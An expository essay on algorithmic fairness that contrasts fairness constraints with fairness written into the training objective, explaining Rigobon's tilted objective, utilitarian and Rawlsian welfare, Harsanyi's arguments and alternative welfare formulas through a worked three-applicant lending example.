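# Fairness as Part of a Learning Algorithm's Objective Rather Than a Constraint on It

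## Objectives, constraints and two measures of the good

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning concerned with how the benefits and errors of automated prediction fall on different people. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide whom to screen for a disease, and courts to decide on detention and sentencing. A model that performs well overall can still serve some of these people badly. A designer can try to prevent this in two broad ways. She can impose a *constraint*, a condition that any acceptable model has to meet, or she can write fairness into the *objective*, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for the second approach. He treats the total good of a population and the good of its worst-off member separately, and asks how much of one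 a designer would give up for more of the other.

### What training minimises

Supervised learning starts from records of past cases. Each record holds some facts about a person (income, debts, earlier loans) and the outcome to predict (whether the person repaid). A *model* is a rule that turns the facts into a prediction. The *loss* is a number for how badly a model does on one person, often the square of the error. Training is then a search, among all the models of some type, for the one with the lowest average loss:

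$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ picks out a model, n is the number of people, and ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of person i under that model.

Suppose a lender has three applicants and three candidate models, with these losses:

| Model | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

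Ordinary training picks A because it minimizes only the average loss. A model that gave everyone a loss of 2 would do equally well, since its average is the same.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, deny that maximising accuracy is a neutral starting point to which fairness is added. They write social welfare as an average of individual benefits, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. Maximising accuracy is the special case in which everyone has the same weight and gains the same amount from a correct prediction. Equal weights and equal gains are both judgements about people, even if nobody made them on purpose.

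The second judgement is often false. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Maximising accuracy takes no account of how much passing matters to each student. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) therefore uses an auction before training, in which people reveal what an accurate prediction is worth to them. Rigobon assumes, more simply, that a person's loss is the harm the model does to that person. He allows other measures of harm, provided the same one applies to everybody. The three-person example also treats loss as harm, so a loss of 4 means that person 3 is badly off.

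### Where fairness enters

Suppose the lender finds a loss of 4 unacceptable. It could add a constraint that nobody's loss may exceed 3.5. This rules out A, however good its average, and B has the lowest average of the remaining models.

Another remedy is a *penalty*. The lender keeps the average in the objective and adds a multiple of the gap between the highest and lowest losses. If the multiple is 0.1, A scores 2.3 and still wins. If it is 0.5, A scores 3.5, B scores 3 and C scores 2.5, so C wins. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 341 publications, likewise distinguishes penalties, which raise the loss when a classifier discriminates, from constraints, which set a level of bias that training may not exceed. In an early project in 2010, Kamiran and colleagues tried both approaches with decision trees, which classify people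 by repeatedly splitting them on some feature. One version allowed only splits that did not discriminate. Two others combined the effects on accuracy and discrimination into a single score.

The lender could also replace the average with a formula that scores the whole list of losses. Economists call such a formula a *social welfare function*. One of the simplest uses the maximum loss as the score, and it selects C. The tilted objective, Rigobon's own proposal, is an exponential formula that moves from the average to the maximum as one parameter grows.

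The problem still has constraints under this last route. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, give the example of a hospital with a fixed budget and more patients than it can treat. The budget is a constraint under any view of fairness. The social welfare function ranks the ways of spending it by how many years of healthy life each patient ends up with. Chen and Hooker also point out that a designer can use the same function as the objective, or maximise something else, such as revenue, and add a constraint that the welfare score not fall below some floor.

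### Which idea of fairness enters

Although the penalty on the gap is part of the objective, it measures departure from equality. A fourth model on the lender's list, with losses (4, 4, 4), would have a gap of zero. Once the multiple in the penalty exceeds two-thirds, the penalised objective ranks this model above A, though it makes persons 1 and 2 much worse off and person 3 no better off. An objective based only on the worst-off person's loss ranks the two models equally. A *leximax* rule, which breaks such ties by comparing the losses of the second-worst-off person, ranks A higher.

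So there are two separate questions here, and discussions of fair algorithms tend to run them together.

| | As a constraint | In the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Require equal rates across groups | Penalise the gap between people or groups |
| The worst-off | Put a ceiling on the highest loss | Minimise the highest loss |

Rigobon describes both the usual constraints and the usual penalties as egalitarian. He is right about the ones he has in mind, but a constraint need not be egalitarian. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use both cells of the bottom row. They first look for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. They then relax the problem by setting a ceiling on group error and finding the model with the lowest overall error that keeps every group under it. Neither version requires or rewards equality between groups. *Fairness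 Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) likewise argues that equality is only one element of fairness and that welfare and risk matter too. As Rigobon notes, its welfare function serves as a constraint on a model that otherwise maximises accuracy.

Still, most work in the field began in the top row. Its standard tools are *parity criteria*, which require some rate to be the same across groups such as races or sexes. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group gets the loan. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, so among the people who would repay, the same share of each group gets the loan. *Equalized odds* is stricter. It also requires equal false positive rates, so among the people who would default, the same share of each group gets the loan.

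Demographic parity resembles the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats demographic parity as a stronger version of that rule. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the other two criteria, equalised odds and equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They objected that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor, since a lender who foresaw every default would still approve groups at different rates if they repaid at different rates. Their method is a clear example of a fairness constraint, because it minimises expected loss subject to equalised odds or equal opportunity.

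Fairness research began mostly with conditions of this kind, though not always as strict constraints. Among the training-time methods listed in a survey by Hort and colleagues, the first penalties date from 2010 and 2011 and the first constraints from 2012. Both usually rely on group definitions of fairness. Differences in selection rates are the most popular measure in the survey, with 136 publications, and equal opportunity is second, with 91. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, describes adherence to such criteria as common practice but warns that they often harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

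Rosenfeld and Xu object more generally that fairness constraints can make benefits equal but cannot express how much benefit there is in total. Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, because Hardt and colleagues minimise loss, which is a measure of the total. But they minimise it only among predictors that satisfy parity, so their formulation sets no rate at which parity can be traded for a larger total.

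### Utilitarian good and Rawlsian good

*Utilitarian good* is the sum or average of everyone's outcomes. For losses, more utilitarian good means a lower average. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and it is attractive because it counts each person equally. It is notorious for allowing a large enough gain to some people to justify harm to others. Replacing model C with model A lowers the losses of persons 1 and 2 by 1.5 each and raises person 3's loss by 1.5. A utilitarian approves of this change, and would approve just as much if person 3 had started out the worst off.

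*Rawlsian good* is the outcome of the worst-off person. For losses, more of it means a lower maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{i}\ \ell_i(\theta)$$

This rule is called *maximin* when applied to benefits, because it makes the smallest benefit as large as possible, and *minimax* when applied to losses. It guards against sacrificing person 3 but almost ignores persons 1 and 2. Data analysts tend to discard outliers, the few cases that a model fits very badly, as noise, but Rigobon concludes that a Rawlsian designer would judge the model entirely by the worst outlier.

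Both definitions have a group version, and much of the literature works with groups. The designer averages the losses within each group. Group utilitarian good is low average loss across the groups, which is the same as the individual version if each group counts in proportion to its size. Group Rawlsian good is low average loss in the worst-off group. Rigobon characterises this second measure as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. If persons 1 and 3 form one group and person 2 forms another, the average losses under model A are 2.5 for the first group and 1 for the second, so the worst-off group has 2.5. The worst-off group also has 2.5 under model C. The group Rawlsian measure therefore rates A and C as equal, because person 1's low loss offsets person 3's loss of 4 in the group average.

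That is an argument for looking at individuals, and Rigobon mostly does. His version also needs no group labels. But he concedes that individual fairness can be hard to measure, and that a model fair to the people in the training records may not be fair to new people. Diana and colleagues note that the group version allows overlapping groups, such as women and Black women. It also works without giving the finished model anyone's race or sex, which matters in fields like credit and insurance, where using those attributes for prediction can be illegal.

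Maximin is called "Rawlsian", but it corresponds to only one part of the theory of John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who proposed principles for the main institutions of a society. That part is his *difference principle*, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates it with the lifetime-average incomes of three groups in four imaginary economies. The principle selects an economy where the poorest group gets 30,000 and the richest 150,000 over one where the poorest get 20,000 and the richest 500,000, and also over one where everybody gets 10,000. Rawls starts from equality but accepts departures from it that help those at the bottom. The people who choose principles in his thought experiment, the *original position*, do not know what place in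 society they will occupy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they care about how much they have and are indifferent to how it compares with what others have.

Rawls puts two requirements before the difference principle. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, and people with equal talent and motivation must have equal chances at positions of advantage, whatever their family background. Pablo Gilabert's entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* (2015), explains that liberty takes priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity over the difference principle. Rawls allows no trade-offs between them in reasonably favourable conditions. In optimisation terms, the first two requirements behave like constraints and only the difference principle looks like an objective, so a lending model with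 a low maximum loss satisfies at most one part of Rawls's theory. Rigobon assumes that the first two requirements already hold, but admits that systemic inequality gives reason to doubt it.

### Bundles and the frontier

In economics, a *bundle* is a combination of amounts of different goods. Each of the lender's models delivers a bundle of utilitarian and Rawlsian good, measured by average loss and maximum loss respectively. These losses are (2, 4) for A, (2.4, 3.2) for B and (2.5, 2.5) for C, where a lower loss means more good.

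An option is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other option does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. All three models are on it, since each step from A to B to C lowers the maximum loss and raises the average. The model with losses (4, 4, 4) is not, because A has the same maximum and half the average. Welfare economists usually define the frontier in terms of people, as Rosenfeld and Xu do, so that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This section uses the two measures in place of people.

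The frontier rules out some bundles but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. A utilitarian picks A and a Rawlsian picks C. Someone who cares about both goods needs preferences over bundles, which economists describe with an *indifference curve*, a line through all the bundles that a person values equally. A designer might, for example, value A the same as a bundle with an average loss of 2.4 and a maximum of 3.4. Those two bundles lie on one of her curves, and she must prefer B to A, because B has the same average as the second bundle and a lower maximum. The slope of the curve is her *marginal rate of substitution*, which is how much additional average loss she would accept for a small cut in the maximum. Between the two bundles she values equally, she accepts an average of two-thirds of a unit of average loss for each unit cut from the maximum. Moving from B to C raises the average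 loss by 0.1 and lowers the maximum by 0.7, so she will stop at B only if her rate has fallen below one-seventh by then.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a more realistic example of this choice. They simulate a city that pays for rides to court because people who miss hearings can be arrested. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides are more expensive. Spending the budget to get as many extra people to court as possible yields 730 appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Raising that share to half reduces appearances to 710. Whether the change is worth losing 20 appearances depends on the rate at which someone would trade appearances for an equal split of rides, and they say that no single answer is correct.

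Rigobon's case against constraints rests on this rate. He argues that treating a low maximum loss as a constraint assumes an infinite rate of substitution, as if the designer would give up any amount of utilitarian good to meet it. If the lender sets a ceiling of 3, it must choose C, however much worse C's average is. Once a model is under the ceiling, reducing the worst-off person's loss further counts for nothing. Few people would describe their own values that way. But a ceiling is easy to state, and a designer may not know her rate or may have to answer to others whose rates differ from hers. A designer who cares about both goods still has to decide how to choose among A, B and C, and in what form to give the algorithm that preference.

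## Theory: writing the preference as an objective

Rigobon proposes that the designer train a model to minimise a single formula, the *tilted objective*:

$$L(\theta;\lambda)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda \ell_i(\theta)}\right)$$

The parameter λ (lambda) can be any positive number. L is close to the average loss when λ is near zero and approaches the maximum loss as λ grows. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) had already brought the formula into machine learning. Rigobon adds a moral interpretation and a stronger convergence theorem.

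### From average loss to maximum loss

Model A from the lender's list has losses of 1, 1 and 4. With λ set to 0.5, multiplying each loss by λ and taking the exponential gives 1.65, 1.65 and 7.39. Their average is 3.56, the logarithm of that is 1.27, and dividing by λ gives L = 2.54. The logarithm and the division undo the exponential and the multiplication, so L is in units of loss. If everyone has a loss of 2.5, as in model C, L is 2.5 whatever λ is. If losses are unequal, L is between the average and the maximum, because the exponential inflates large losses before they are averaged.

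| λ | L for A (1, 1, 4) | L for B (2, 2, 3.2) | L for C (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.42 | 2.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.50 | B |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.50 | C |

A has the lowest score until λ reaches about 0.44. B then has the lowest until about 0.59, and C from there on.

The limit at zero follows from two approximations. When λ is very small, the exponential of λℓ is roughly 1 + λℓ, so the average inside the logarithm is roughly 1 plus λ times the average loss. The logarithm of 1 + x is roughly x when x is small, so the logarithm is roughly λ times the average loss. Dividing by λ leaves the average loss.

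At the other end, the largest exponential dominates the sum. The sum is at least as big as its largest term and at most n times as big, which gives

$$\max_i \ell_i-\frac{\log n}{\lambda}\ \le\ L\ \le\ \max_i \ell_i$$

The gap shrinks to zero as λ grows, but slowly in a large population. With a million people, log n is about 13.8, so a λ of 138 is needed to guarantee that L is within 0.1 of the maximum. At a moderate λ, one person's high loss can have almost no effect on L. If one person in a million has a loss of 4 and everyone else has a loss of 1, L at λ = 1 is 1.00002.

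### Training with the tilted objective

These limits concern the score of a fixed model, but a designer wants to know which model has the lowest score. With three candidates, that model is settled once the scores converge, but with infinitely many, every model's score can converge while the lowest point keeps shifting. Rigobon's main theorem rules this out under three conditions. The set of possible outcomes must be compact (closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive), the set of predictions the models can make for any given person must also be compact, and the loss must be continuous. The minimisers of L then converge to a minimiser of average loss as λ goes to zero and to a minimiser of maximum loss as λ goes to infinity. For the limit at zero, he replaces L with the average of (e^{λℓ} − 1)/λ, which has the same minimiser at each λ and increases with λ. On a compact set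 this makes the convergence uniform, and a standard result on Γ-convergence then implies that the minimisers converge too. Linear regression with unrestricted coefficients fails the compactness condition on predictions as he states it, because its predictions are unbounded.

If several models share the lowest maximum loss, the theorem guarantees only that the limit is one of them. Rigobon conjectures that it is the leximax choice. This is easy to check for a finite list, because the exponentials of equal largest losses cancel and the next-largest loss decides the comparison when λ is large enough. Like leximax, L ranks A above the model with losses of (4, 4, 4), and it does so at any finite λ.

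Training usually works by gradient descent, in which an algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. For the average loss, that direction is the plain average of the directions that would help each person. For L it is a weighted average, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\lambda \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \ell_j}}$$

Under model A, person 3 has 40% of the weight at λ = 0.1, 69% at λ = 0.5 and 91% at λ = 1. The ratio of two people's weights is the exchange rate between their losses. At λ = 0.5, a tiny cut in person 3's loss makes up for a rise about 4.5 times as large in person 1's, since the exponential of 0.5 × (4 − 1) is about 4.5. Rigobon compares this with the difference principle. A strict Rawlsian accepts no harm to the worst-off person for the sake of others, whereas L permits it if the others gain enough. The gain required grows exponentially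 with λ and with the gap between their losses.

L is convex whenever every individual loss is convex in the model's parameters, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and non-decreasing in each loss. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. (Rigobon's proof has "non-negative" where it needs "non-decreasing", but the result stands.) Linear and logistic regression meet the condition, but neural networks generally do not. The maximum of convex losses is also convex, but it has kinks where the worst-off person changes, whereas L is smooth at every finite λ.

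A high λ makes training slower, since L then bends sharply near those kinks and long steps overshoot. Rigobon adapts a bound from the earlier work on tilting. Suppose the curvature of every loss lies between C_min and C_max, and the squared length of its gradient is at most C. Each step then multiplies the remaining error by at most

$$1-\frac{C_{\min}}{C_{\max}+2C\lambda}$$

If the three constants are 1, 10 and 5, each step is guaranteed to remove at least 1/11 of the remaining error at λ = 0.1, but only 1/110 at λ = 10. Actual training can be faster. Li, Beirami and colleagues report in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) that their methods took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training in all their case studies. Rigobon saved time by starting the search at each λ from the solution for a slightly smaller λ.

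L also has a statistical drawback. Suppose the data come from a true model plus random noise, and the loss treats errors in either direction alike, as squared error does. Rigobon shows that the true model then satisfies the condition for a minimum of L, on average over samples, only if the noise is symmetric. Ordinary least squares requires only that the noise average zero. For example, if a single prediction must serve four people whose outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 10, predicting the mean, 2.5, minimizes the average squared error, while predicting 5, halfway between the extremes, minimizes the maximum. Raising λ on skewed data therefore moves the prediction away from the best estimate of the average outcome, and a designer should do so only if she accepts that.

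### Choosing behind the veil

Suppose a person knows the three applicants' losses under each of the lender's models but not which applicant she will be. She has a one-in-three chance of being each of them. If she cared only about her expected loss, she would pick A. If she instead dislikes risk, so that a loss of ℓ hurts her in proportion to e^{λℓ}, her expected hurt is proportional to the average inside the logarithm in L. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ doesn't change the order of the models, so she picks the model that minimises L. Rigobon calls this a relaxation of Rawls's original position.

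Economists call λ her *absolute risk aversion*. Here L is the sure loss she finds exactly as bad as the gamble. At λ = 0.5, she is indifferent between taking her chances under A and losing 2.54 for certain. A designer could find someone's λ by asking for the largest sure loss she would accept to avoid A. An answer of 3 corresponds to a λ of about 1.

The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment of this kind in 1955 to defend utilitarianism. He held that a moral judgement is the choice a person would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and that a rational person in that position maximises her expected utility, which is the average utility of the society. Rawls, writing about fifteen years later, held that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy and should judge a society by its worst one. *What is the general Welfare?*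 (2025) points out that both men claimed every rational person would agree with them, though they disagreed with each other. Critics have doubted that anyone could know this about either view.

In a 1975 essay, Harsanyi replied that maximin would make ordinary life impossible, because it considers only the worst case, however unlikely. Suppose someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Under maximin she must stay, because the plane might crash. The moral version of the objection is that maximin would double the losses of a million people to lower the highest loss from 4 to 3.999. This is a serious objection to maximin as a general rule of choice, but Rawls did not offer it as one. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) notes that he meant his principle for the design of social institutions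 and for goods that any rational person would want. The paper also presents a version of his argument that does not involve gambling. In this version, a person can rationally accept a policy that leaves her worst off only if the worst-off person would have fared even worse under every other policy. Person 3 can therefore object to A, since nobody loses more than 2.5 under C.

The tilted objective seems to put the two thinkers at opposite ends of one scale, but its assumptions are Harsanyi's: equal chances and expected utility. It reaches Rawls's conclusion only by making the person infinitely afraid of risk, and that was not his argument. A formula in the paper by Li and colleagues suggests a reading closer to his. L also equals

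$$\max_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i q_i\log(n q_i)\right\}$$

where q is any set of probabilities over the n places. On this reading the person is not averse to risk at all, but she doubts that her chances are equal. She considers the least favourable odds and discounts them by how far they depart from equality. For A at λ = 0.5, those odds give her a 69% chance of being person 3 and an expected loss of 3.07. The discount is 0.53, which leaves 2.54 as before. As λ grows the discount disappears, and she plans for the worst place because nothing tells her that it is unlikely.

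Harsanyi's second argument needs no veil. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises the theorem: if every individual and the social planner rank risky prospects by expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, then the planner's ranking must be utilitarian. Mixing two lotteries averages the expected utilities of the individuals and the planner alike, so the planner's utility must be a linear function of the individuals' utilities. The theorem yields a weighted sum, and a requirement of impartiality makes the weights equal. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem formally and notes that a person's utility is fixed only up to a shift and a change of scale, so her choices alone are not enough to compare her utility with anyone else's.

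Suppose two people can either each take a sure loss of 2.2 or toss a coin that gives one of them a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 4. If both care only about expected loss, they prefer the coin toss, which has an expected loss of 2. But either result leaves one person at 0 and the other at 4, for which L is 2.87 at λ = 0.5. L is only 2.2 for the sure loss, so a planner who uses L to judge final outcomes will impose the sure loss against the wishes of both.

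Whether this is an objection to Rigobon depends on what a loss measures. He first defines it as the disutility a person experiences, but later supposes that it causes disutility in proportion to e^{λℓ}. These statements cannot both be true if "disutility" means the same thing in each. If ℓ already measures utility as it guides people's choices under risk, Harsanyi's theorem rules out the further transformation by λ. If ℓ is a squared error or a sum of money, the exponential may convert it into utility, in which case L is an ordinary utilitarian objective and λ describes the people affected. Rigobon himself says that L is effectively utilitarian with respect to a particular measure of utility.

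Some economists reject the theorem's premises. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) observes that one of Harsanyi's axioms requires society to have exactly the same attitude to risk as the individual. It argues that a person should be more cautious when acting for others than when acting for herself. That would justify the designer of a lending model in choosing a higher λ than the applicants would choose for themselves, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

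Another worry is that an attitude to risk is not an attitude to inequality, although the same formula can express both. In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) apply it to the distances people travel to services, without a veil of ignorance. They call the result the Kolm–Pollak *equally-distributed equivalent*, the distance that, if everyone had to travel it, would be exactly as good for society as the actual distances. Four people who travel 0, 0, 200 and 200 average 100, but at a typical level of aversion to inequality the equivalent is 124. Under either reading, it does not matter who bears which loss. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) treats this as the standard requirement of impartiality, since a planner would otherwise have preferences about who receives welfare.

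Yet a person's attitude to risk can differ from her attitude to inequality. A person who gambles sets her own possible gains against her own possible losses, whereas under model A, person 3 bears the loss of 4 and gets nothing from the low losses of persons 1 and 2. Someone could happily take big risks with her own money and still think it wrong to arrange a society that way. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* cites economists who relate the two attitudes in theory and others who measure them separately in experiments. So a λ obtained by asking people about gambles is evidence of how much inequality they would accept, but a designer cannot infer one directly from the other.

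### λ and preferences over bundles

L depends on more than a model's bundle of average and maximum loss. For small λ it is approximately

$$L\approx \text{average}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\times\text{variance}$$

where the variance is the average squared distance of the losses from their mean. A has a variance of 2, so the approximation at λ = 0.1 gives 2.10, as in the table. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of models including linear and logistic regression, raising λ slightly above zero reduces the variance of the losses.

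Using the approximation in place of L is a mistake when λ is large. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) considers a related score for benefits, the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The equivalent score for losses adds the multiple instead of subtracting it. With a multiple of one, losses of (2, 2, 0) score 2.28 and losses of (2, 2, 2) score 2, so minimising the score favours raising the third person's loss from 0 to 2, although nobody gains. L never favours such a change, because raising anyone's loss always raises L.

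L has a problem of its own, shown by an example in one of Rigobon's footnotes. One model gives losses of (1, 2, 3) and another gives (0.5, 2.75, 2.75). Both average 2, but the second has a lower maximum, so anyone who cares only about the bundle must prefer it. But the second also has a higher variance, 1.125 against 0.667, and L is lower for the first model when λ is below about 2.4 and lower for the second only above that value. Rigobon reverses the direction in the footnote, but his main point, that L can rank two models differently when their averages are equal, is correct.

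Minimizing L can also miss a bundle on the frontier. Suppose we replace B with a model whose losses are (1.85, 1.85, 3.6). It has a lower maximum than A and a lower average than C, so a designer could reasonably want it. But no value of λ selects it, because A beats it when λ is below about 0.46 and C beats both above that.

One could take this as a criticism of the bundles instead. Two people are badly off under (0.5, 2.75, 2.75), but only one is under (1, 2, 3). The average and maximum leave out the second-worst-off person, whom the designer may well care about. Still, λ is not the designer's marginal rate of substitution, and no fixed value of it expresses a preference between the two goods. Rigobon's own procedure uses λ only to generate options. The designer trains a model for each of many values of λ, plots each model's average and maximum loss, and picks the point she likes best, so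 her preferences enter at the end. He also suggests choosing λ based on the risk appetite of the people the model affects, which is a separate procedure and may well give a different answer.

### Shifts, rescaling and the choice of units

Adding the same amount to everyone's loss adds that amount to L and leaves the ranking of models unchanged. If the lender charges every applicant a fee that adds 10 units to their loss, A is still the best model at λ = 0.1 and C at λ = 1. With the exponential form, the ranking also stays the same when an unrelated random loss falls on every applicant alike, whichever model the lender uses. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) proves a related result for policies with uncertain payoffs to several groups. A planner who welcomes any gain to any group, and whose rankings do not change with background risk, must evaluate policies by a mixture of exponential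 formulas applied to weighted sums of the groups' payoffs.

Multiplying every loss by the same number is another matter. If k is the multiplier,

$$L(k\ell;\lambda)=k\,L(\ell;k\lambda)$$

so rescaling the losses has the same effect on the ranking as rescaling λ. Suppose the losses are in thousands of dollars and the lender trains at λ = 0.5, which selects B. If an analyst enters the same losses in hundreds of dollars and leaves λ alone, each number is ten times as large, the effective λ is 5, and C wins. In tens of thousands the effective λ is 0.05 and A wins. A value of λ means nothing without its unit, and two studies that both report λ = 1 may have used very different degrees of aversion.

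Horton and colleagues deal with this by choosing a pure number ε for the strength of aversion and multiplying it by a factor computed from the data, the sum of the distances divided by the sum of their squares. The factor shrinks as the distances grow, so the units cancel out. For model A it is 6/18, or one-third. They describe strengths between 0.5 and 2 as typical, which for the lender means a λ between about 0.17 and 0.67. A, B and C each win at some values in that range, so the convention settles the units but leaves the moral choice open. The factor also depends on a distribution that is unknown until the problem is solved, so Horton and colleagues estimate it, solve, and solve again with a better estimate if necessary. A second run was nearly exact in all their tests.

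Economists have long called these properties *translation invariance* and *scale invariance*. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) attributes the first to Kolm–Pollak preferences, the family that includes L, and the second to Kolm–Atkinson preferences, which depend on ratios. Among formulas that add up some function of each person's outcome, only the plain sum has both properties. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) find no consensus on whether fairness measures should be absolute or relative, but suggest that absolute measures may suit a fairness term added to an objective.

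Sensitivity to scale can be defended. Doubling every loss doubles the stakes, and Rigobon thinks decisions with grave consequences, such as those in credit and criminal justice, should give more weight to the worst-off. With λ fixed and losses in a common unit of harm, L does this automatically. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a study of triage and similar ethical trade-offs, states an axiom of this sort for benefits. If an unequal distribution is better than giving everyone an amount c, then the same distribution with every benefit halved must be better than giving everyone half of c. Aversion to inequality can therefore grow with the stakes but not shrink. The Kolm–Pollak formula for benefits satisfies the axiom. But this defence works only if losses measure harm on a common scale, which squared prediction errors rarely do.

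### Other formulas

Several other social welfare functions also range from a utilitarian to a Rawlsian ranking. They differ in what they leave out and in which of the lender's models they can select.

| Formula | Ignores a common shift | Ignores a common rescaling | Lender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted objective | Yes | No | A, then B, then C as λ grows |
| Weighted sum of average and maximum | Yes | Yes | A or C |
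| Generalised Gini function | Yes | Yes | A or C |
| Alpha-fairness at α = 1 | No | Yes | C, B or A, depending on how the lender turns losses into benefits |
| Hooker–Williams threshold rule | Yes | No | A or C |

The most direct way to write a preference over bundles is a weighted sum of the two goods, with weight γ on the average and 1 − γ on the maximum. This makes the marginal rate of substitution constant, which is a strong assumption. Moving from A to B raises the average loss by 0.4 and cuts the maximum by 0.8, so a designer makes that move only if her rate is at least one-half. She stops at B only if her rate is one-seventh or less. No constant rate meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects B. L does select B, because its weights in effect change from model to model. At λ = 0.5, L equals a weighted sum with γ = 0.73 for model A and γ = 0.89 for model B. Chen and Hooker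 object to weighted sums on practical grounds, because it is hard to say what any particular weight means or why one should choose it.

The *generalised Gini function* sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives each rank a weight, with the largest weight at the bottom. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) uses it as one of its two main examples. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives maximin. The weighted sum of average and maximum is a special case that gives extra weight only to the worst-off person, while the general form can also give extra weight to the second-worst-off. The weights depend on rank and not on the size of the losses, so the worst-off person counts no more when her loss is 40 than when it is 4, whereas under L her weight would be far larger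 at 40. In the lender's example, persons 1 and 2 always have equal losses, and the function reduces to the weighted sum.

*Alpha-fairness* applies to benefits and compares them by ratio. It raises each person's benefit u to the power 1 − α, adds up the results and divides the total by 1 − α. If α is 1, it adds up the logarithms of the benefits instead. Setting α to zero gives the utilitarian sum, and the ranking approaches maximin as α grows. A gain of one unit to a person with benefit u_i makes up for a loss of (u_j/u_i)^α units to someone better off with benefit u_j. If α is 2 and the first person has half as much as the second, one unit gained by the first makes up for four lost by the second. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies a family of this kind to generative AI tools that must decide when to ask the user a question, and cites the single trade-off parameter as an advantage. Chen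 and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula. That seems too strong, because behind the veil of ignorance α is a degree of relative risk aversion, though this interpretation brings back the doubts about treating risk as inequality.

A better objection to high values of α is that they can score equality no higher than extreme inequality. At α = 1, benefits of (10, 10) score the same as (0.1, 1000), since both products are 100, even though one person in the second case has almost nothing. At α = 2, (10, 10) scores the same as a benefit of 5 for one person and an unlimited benefit for the other. The exponential formula for benefits has the same weakness in a milder form, but losses cannot fall below zero, which limits how large one person's benefit can be.

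Alpha-fairness is also poorly suited to losses. Horton and colleagues reject Atkinson's version for burdens such as distance because it assumes that higher numbers are better. The lender could define a benefit as some ceiling minus the loss, but the result then depends on the ceiling. With α = 1 and the same applicants, C has the highest product of benefits at a ceiling of 4.2, B at 5, and A at 6. L gives the same ranking for any ceiling, which is a good reason to prefer it when the data consist of losses with no natural upper limit.

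The *Hooker–Williams rule* replaces a weight with a threshold Δ, in the same units as benefit. For two people, it is a maximin rule if their benefits are within Δ of each other and a utilitarian rule if the gap is wider. For larger groups, it counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as having that person's benefit, and everyone else as having their own. In the lender's case, the rule selects A if Δ is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Policymakers can discuss Δ directly, by asking how close to the worst-off person someone must be to deserve priority. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) adapts the rule to programmes in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. Its version gives priority to patients who are hard to match, but limits how many transplants the programme gives up for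 them.

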